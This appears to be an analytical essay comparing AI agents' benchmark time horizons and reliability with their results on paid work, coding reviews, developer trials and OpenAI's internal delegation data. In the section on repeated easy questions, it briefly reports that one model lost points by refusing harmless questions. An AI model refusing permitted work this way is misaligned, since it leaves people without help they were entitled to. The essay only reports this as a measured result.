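When k = 1, the risk of failure is constant. Hamilton's estimates of k for models cluster around 0.6, so models do better than the table suggests on very long tasks and worse on short ones. At k = 0.6, the 40-hour agent's 80% horizon falls from 13 hours to six, and its 99% horizon falls from 35 minutes to about two minutes. METR's type of curve fitted the same data slightly better, but its 99% horizon was 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability, which much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain.

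The risk may only appear to fall as tasks get longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks can produce the same kind of curve when the risk is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon on half of its tasks and a ten-hour horizon on the rest. It will complete 72% of all one-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, that would imply a success rate of about 4% at ten hours. The actual rate is 25%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier group.

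A model can handle a step well on its own but do worse on it as part of a longer task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many, and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In every experiment, the models were less accurate on the shared steps when the task was longer. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for much of the effect. Success rates measured on short tasks may therefore not hold when those tasks are combined into a long job.

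### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

Models can be unreliable even on tasks that take a minute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers had each model answer every question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each.

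The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but got all 16 answers right in only 86% of the groups on average. The last column of the table shows the expected result if errors fell at random across all questions and attempts.

| Model | One answer right | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
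| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Small differences between models on one try become large over sixteen tries. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29 points behind in the second, though about four of those points come from it refusing harmless questions. All the models do better than the random-error column predicts, because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. On average across the 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model gets wrong every time.

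An employer can learn which tasks a model always fails and give them to someone else. But if the model fails a task only some of the time, somebody has to check the result every time.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the test makes models look less reliable than they would on a random selection of easy questions. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable, because nobody asked them to answer sixteen times. People working without tools answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers had removed the questions that more than one person in four got wrong.

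People and models make different mistakes. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Offices have procedures for catching people's mistakes, and these may miss a model's.

### What a job includes besides its tasks

Someone who writes a test question has already decided what the problem is and which facts are relevant. At work, making those decisions is often the difficult part. For example, a client may ask a lawyer to enforce a contract when a settlement would serve the client better. A lawyer who drafts the claim has then done the wrong task, even if the claim is excellent.

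Much of the information needed to do a job is specific to the workplace. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on questions that arise during wound care after an operation. Given only the immediate interaction, the models gave unacceptable answers 68% of the time on average. Adding a description of the procedure reduced this to 63%, and adding the patient's aftercare handout reduced it to 55%. A language model graded the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. An experienced nurse would already know most of this background, but someone has to find it and give it to a model. However, giving models the whole procedure seemed to make them describe steps too early.

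Agent benchmarks cover more of a job than exam questions do, but they still simplify it. Ord points out that METR's original tasks involved no other agents and few limits on resources. Kwa and colleagues read through early agents' failed attempts and found that the agents struggled most when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information. Later agents are much better at long tasks, but benchmarks with stated goals and automatic scoring can't measure how much they have improved at work that lacks both.

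### Imperfect tests and useful models

No exam perfectly predicts how well a person will do a job, so it would be unfair to demand that a benchmark do so for a model. Martínez doubts that the bar exam is a good measure of competence even in human lawyers, but nobody concludes that law firms should ignore it.

An exam result is only part of what employers know about a person. Most candidates for the bar have spent years at law school, and firms interview them and supervise their early work. Employers can give some weight to IQ scores because researchers have compared many people's scores with their work. The fair standard for both people and models is evidence, from the group being judged, that those who score higher on the test do better work.

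The other objection is that a model doesn't have to fill a whole job to be useful. This is right, and it changes how much reliability one needs. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, a model does it correctly 80% of the time, and checking the result takes ten minutes. If the person redoes every failed attempt from scratch, the average time is 10 + 0.2 × 60, or 22 minutes. Even a model that succeeds only half the time brings the average down to 40 minutes. In general, using the model saves time whenever

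checking time < success rate × time to do the task oneself

If checking takes 50 minutes instead of ten, the model with 80% success no longer saves any time, because the average rises to 62 minutes. The calculation also assumes that the check catches every error, and it ignores the time the model takes. Programmers can often come close to these assumptions with automatic tests that run in seconds. But a lawyer who checks a memo may have to read most of the cases it cites, which is much of the work of writing the memo.

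## What happens when models are given real work?

Some researchers have tested models on work that clients or employers once paid for, and others have timed programmers doing their usual work with and without AI. In September 2026, OpenAI published data on how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. These results are more direct evidence about jobs than benchmark scores are, though each covers only certain kinds of work.

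### Two tests built from paid work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Each task comes with the files a person would need and takes a professional about seven hours on average. The model gets one attempt. An expert from the same occupation then compares its work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

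In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 83%. A model exactly as good as the professionals would score slightly above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, it would score 55%. In OpenAI's study, two experts who judged the same pair agreed on which piece of work was better only 71% of the time.

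Scores were far lower on the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month after GDPval. The index consists of 240 complete projects that freelancers had already done, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and video animation. Evaluators compare the agent's files with those the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best agent in the first results, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, later reached 3.75%, or nine projects. Both systems are at least a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how the newest models would do.

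| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, videos, 3D models and other finished projects |
| Average time for a person | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| What graders decide | Which of two pieces of work is better | Whether a client would accept the work |
| Best score in autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Longer projects account for some of this difference. Suppose a model does any seven-hour piece of work well enough 47.6% of the time, and one bad piece spoils the whole project. A 29-hour project contains about four such pieces, so the model would complete it 0.476⁴, or 5%, of the time. But the 29-hour average is misleading, because a few very long projects raise it. Half the projects took the freelancers less than 11.5 hours, and the same calculation predicts a success rate of at least 30% on those. Even if the model failed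 all the others, it would score 15% on the whole index, six times Manus's score.

The kind of work probably matters more. In 2025, models were much better at producing text and spreadsheets than at editing video or building a 3D model, and they often could not check such work by looking at it. Many failures were basic, such as damaged files, missing parts or a video far shorter than the client asked for.

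The two tests also apply different standards. GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, so a model can win with work that a client would send back, if the professional's was worse, or lose with work that is usable. On the Remote Labor Index, a project that is 90% finished gets no credit, although a freelancer might pay for a tool that did that much of the job. GDPval is therefore the better guide for someone who wants a draft of a well-described document, and the Remote Labor Index for someone who wants to commission a whole project and get it back ready to use.

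### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Software projects use both automatic tests and human reviewers to check proposed changes, so researchers can compare the two on the same work. METR did this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a program, and merging it makes it part of the official version. Four maintainers of three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and said whether they would merge them.

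Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent when reviewing human work too, so METR also showed them the original human fixes. The projects had merged all of these fixes, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR adjusted for this by dividing each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's changes, for example, the adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes solved the problem but were hard to read or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the fault properly, and the tests had missed these problems.

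The study shows that a score of 70% on the benchmark could correspond to roughly 35% of tasks finished to the maintainers' standard at the first attempt. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they had only one attempt. A human programmer whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again, and many of the rejected changes probably needed only small repairs. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents were unable to write acceptable code.

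METR also found that the share of changes maintainers would merge rose almost ten percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, though it had less confidence in this result than in the gap between the two. With only a handful of models and three projects, one unusual model could change the slope considerably.

### Does AI make experienced programmers faster?

In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of about five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

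The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had reduced that time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from a model than a newcomer would, and they spent time writing instructions and correcting the results.

The trial is now mainly useful as a warning that people can misjudge their own speed. Its models are far weaker than current ones, but better models would not obviously make people better at judging how much time they have saved. The warning therefore also applies to later evidence, such as the informal estimate by Anthropic's staff that AI makes them about 12 times as fast.

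METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it on 24 February 2026. The report covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
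| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both results of the second trial are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR still thought that AI had probably sped developers up more than these figures suggest, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered.

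Suppose, for example, that AI saves 40% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and nothing on the rest, and that all the tasks take equally long without AI. The true overall saving is 20%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps from the trial, the trial will find a saving of only about 13%.

Timing the work had also become harder, because a developer who starts several agents and then does something else may finish a task later but spend very little time on it. METR decided to change the design of the trial, and its *february 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. These transcripts include work that people would refuse to do without AI, but they don't directly show how long the same person would have taken alone.

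### What OpenAI's researchers delegate to agents

Companies can observe work that no outside trial could reproduce. OpenAI uses an agentic classifier, a model that examines records of researchers' work with coding agents and judges whether the agent succeeded. In its September report, OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

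The November report used an updated method and gave the share of tasks that agents completed without such help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), this share doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March.

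These percentages don't come from a fixed test, and OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Such a change could have a large effect on the overall success rate because success varies widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

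There is some evidence of such a change, since OpenAI reported a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August. But researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If the tasks within each time band became harder, the figures would understate the improvement. It is therefore unclear whether the figures are too high or too low.

Researchers may also intervene when the agent isn't failing, because an early result suggested a better experiment or because answering a question is quicker than waiting for the agent to find the answer. The task then doesn't count as unaided, even if the agent could have finished it alone. The September report described a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks lasting up to a few days "under human direction". With that qualifier, the description is compatible with agents finishing only a third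 of half-day to full-day tasks entirely alone.

Researchers find the agents valuable. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. In a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. But the survey measures belief, and METR's first trial showed that experienced programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. Spending is better evidence of use than of faster work, partly because it also rises when researchers switch to more expensive models.

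#### From success rates to horizons

The two time bands allow an estimate of an internal time horizon using METR's S-shaped curve. The bands' midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October, the log-odds of success fell from −0.16 in the first band to −0.62 in the second, a drop of 0.46 for a doubling in length. Dividing this drop by ln 2 gives a slope β of 0.66. The curve through both points reaches 50% success at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes.

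| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2 times |
| Unaided success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The success rate rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. On a flatter curve, tasks must be much shorter for the success rate to reach 80%.

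Both estimates are rough, especially the 80% horizon, because it extends the curve from tasks that take several hours to tasks that take about 15 minutes. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16. The 50% horizon would change by only about five minutes.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly wrong about real work. The OpenAI data come from the November report, and the Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document that accompanies the model. Naam compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside each company with several estimates derived from benchmarks or forecasts.

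| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the ECI, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from the ECI, for the frontier on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to 26.7 hours, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI (dividing by 133) and about nine minutes for Google (dividing by 177). The two are similar, and OpenAI's is close to the 16 minutes implied by its two time bands. If Naam used the same internal figures in the first row, the ECI predicts an 80% horizon of about six and a half hours for OpenAI's model and six hours for Google's.

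The estimate of 26.7 hours looks too high even for benchmarks. Recent models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Their 80% horizon would be four hours if it is a tenth of that, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, or about 13 hours if the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. The comparison for matching models gives a value between these two, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are more credible than those of 133 and 177.

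#### Is the index at fault?

Naam considers the objection that the ECI may not be the right measure. It covers many subjects besides software, and converting it into a time horizon magnifies any error. But under the Rosetta Stone paper's version of the formula, the ECI would have to be off by about 23 points to explain a 33-fold difference in the horizon, which is nearly the whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

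The ECI may exaggerate the gap, but the gap is also large without it. METR's 50% horizon of about 40 hours is 18 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's October figures imply.

#### Is Anthropic far ahead?

Another objection is that Anthropic's agents may do much better than OpenAI's and Google's. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures, and calls on it to publish them. The objection is plausible because METR found that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025.

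A lead by Anthropic over OpenAI cannot easily explain the ratios for matching models, because these compare a company's internal results with the predicted horizon of its own model. Such a lead would matter for the frontier estimates and for any claim about the whole industry, but it would have to be very large. If the two companies had been level in October 2025 and Anthropic had then progressed twice as fast, by November 2026 it would have been ahead by about 13 months of OpenAI's progress. A 33-fold difference would take 18 months of that progress, even if horizons double every 3.6 months.

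#### Are some of the tasks impossible?

People sometimes give an agent an impossible task, for example because the data they mention doesn't exist or the experiment rests on a mistaken idea. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite when it finds them, but a company's records contain whatever tasks researchers requested, including impossible ones.

Impossible requests matter a great deal at 80% success. If 15% of all requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% were impossible, it would have to complete all the others, and if more than 20% were, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

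If 15% of the tasks behind OpenAI's October figures were impossible, removing them would raise the success rates to 54% and 41%. The 80% horizon would then be about 33 minutes instead of 16, and the 50% horizon 3.5 hours instead of 2.2. Impossible tasks could plausibly account for one of the five doublings in a 33-fold gap. They would account for more if they were more common, but a company would need people to review a sample of failed tasks to find out how common they are.

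#### A newcomer's hour and an expert's hour

Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in how METR and OpenAI estimate task lengths. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and on tasks from METR's own code they took about ten times as long as its engineers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task that OpenAI counts as 12 minutes could count as two hours at METR.

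A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. Together with one doubling for impossible tasks, it would reduce a 33-fold gap to less than twofold. This calculation is generous because the difference in speed is probably smaller on routine work that depends less on knowing the project. Still, it shows that an internal horizon of minutes and a benchmark horizon of hours could both be correct for the same model.

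The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models perform worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, and that people disagree about what this means. METR has said that results on its more expensive tasks are closer to OpenAI's. If so, part of the gap comes from differences between kinds of benchmark task rather than from a difference between benchmarks and real work.

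### Does the gap delay the trend or slow it down?

Naam claims that agents can do much less real work than their benchmark horizons suggest. Naam's second claim, which has very different consequences, is that their horizon for real work is also growing more slowly, so the gap widens every month.

If the first claim alone is true, performance on real work follows the same trend, but later. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which means a delay of about 18 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and almost three years if each takes seven.

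If the second claim is also true, the delay keeps growing. Suppose benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and internal ones every seven months. In a year, benchmark horizons grow tenfold and internal ones 3.3-fold, so a 33-fold gap between them grows to 100-fold. After two years it is more than 300-fold. The next table shows how long an internal 80% horizon of 12 minutes would take to reach eight hours (a working day) and 40 hours (a working week).

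| Doubling time of the internal horizon | Until 8 hours | Until 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 5 months, as for OpenAI's implied 50% horizon | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 7 months, METR's 2025 estimate | 3.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 19 months, as for OpenAI's implied 80% horizon | 8 years | 12 years |

If the starting point is off by a factor of two, these dates shift by only one doubling time, whereas a different growth rate can shift them by a decade. Differences in context and impossible tasks would affect only the starting point, as long as neither changes much over time.

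OpenAI's figures on internal growth support a much slower trend than METR's at an 80% success rate, but only a slightly slower one at 50%. According to Naam, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The calculation from the two time bands also gives slow growth, about 30% from March to October. The 50% horizon implied by the same data doubled about every five months, just above METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

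Tasks made impossible by faulty requests could explain some of that difference. When agents fail mostly because they lack ability, better models raise the success rate at every task length. As the success rate on short tasks approaches the limit set by impossible tasks, it stops rising, and so does the 80% horizon, even while agents continue to improve on longer tasks. The same pattern would appear if agents were making little progress in reliability, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from success rates alone.

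Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder as they lengthen from about two to 30 minutes, and this may also be true of internal work. If so, an agent with a 12-minute horizon would need only a small improvement to reach half an hour, leaving a 13-fold gap to six and a half hours. Nobody has tested whether OpenAI's tasks follow this pattern, and the slow growth of its 80% horizon is some evidence that they don't.

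Models are improving at tasks that call for judgement, but the rate can't yet be measured. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, but they rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America, whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

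A company could learn much more from a fixed sample of its own tasks. It could save several hundred requests from March 2026, have people remove the impossible ones, and give the rest to every later model under the same conditions. Researchers' changing habits would then not affect the results. The scores would still understate what a researcher and an agent can do together, because the agents would work without the help that people normally give them.
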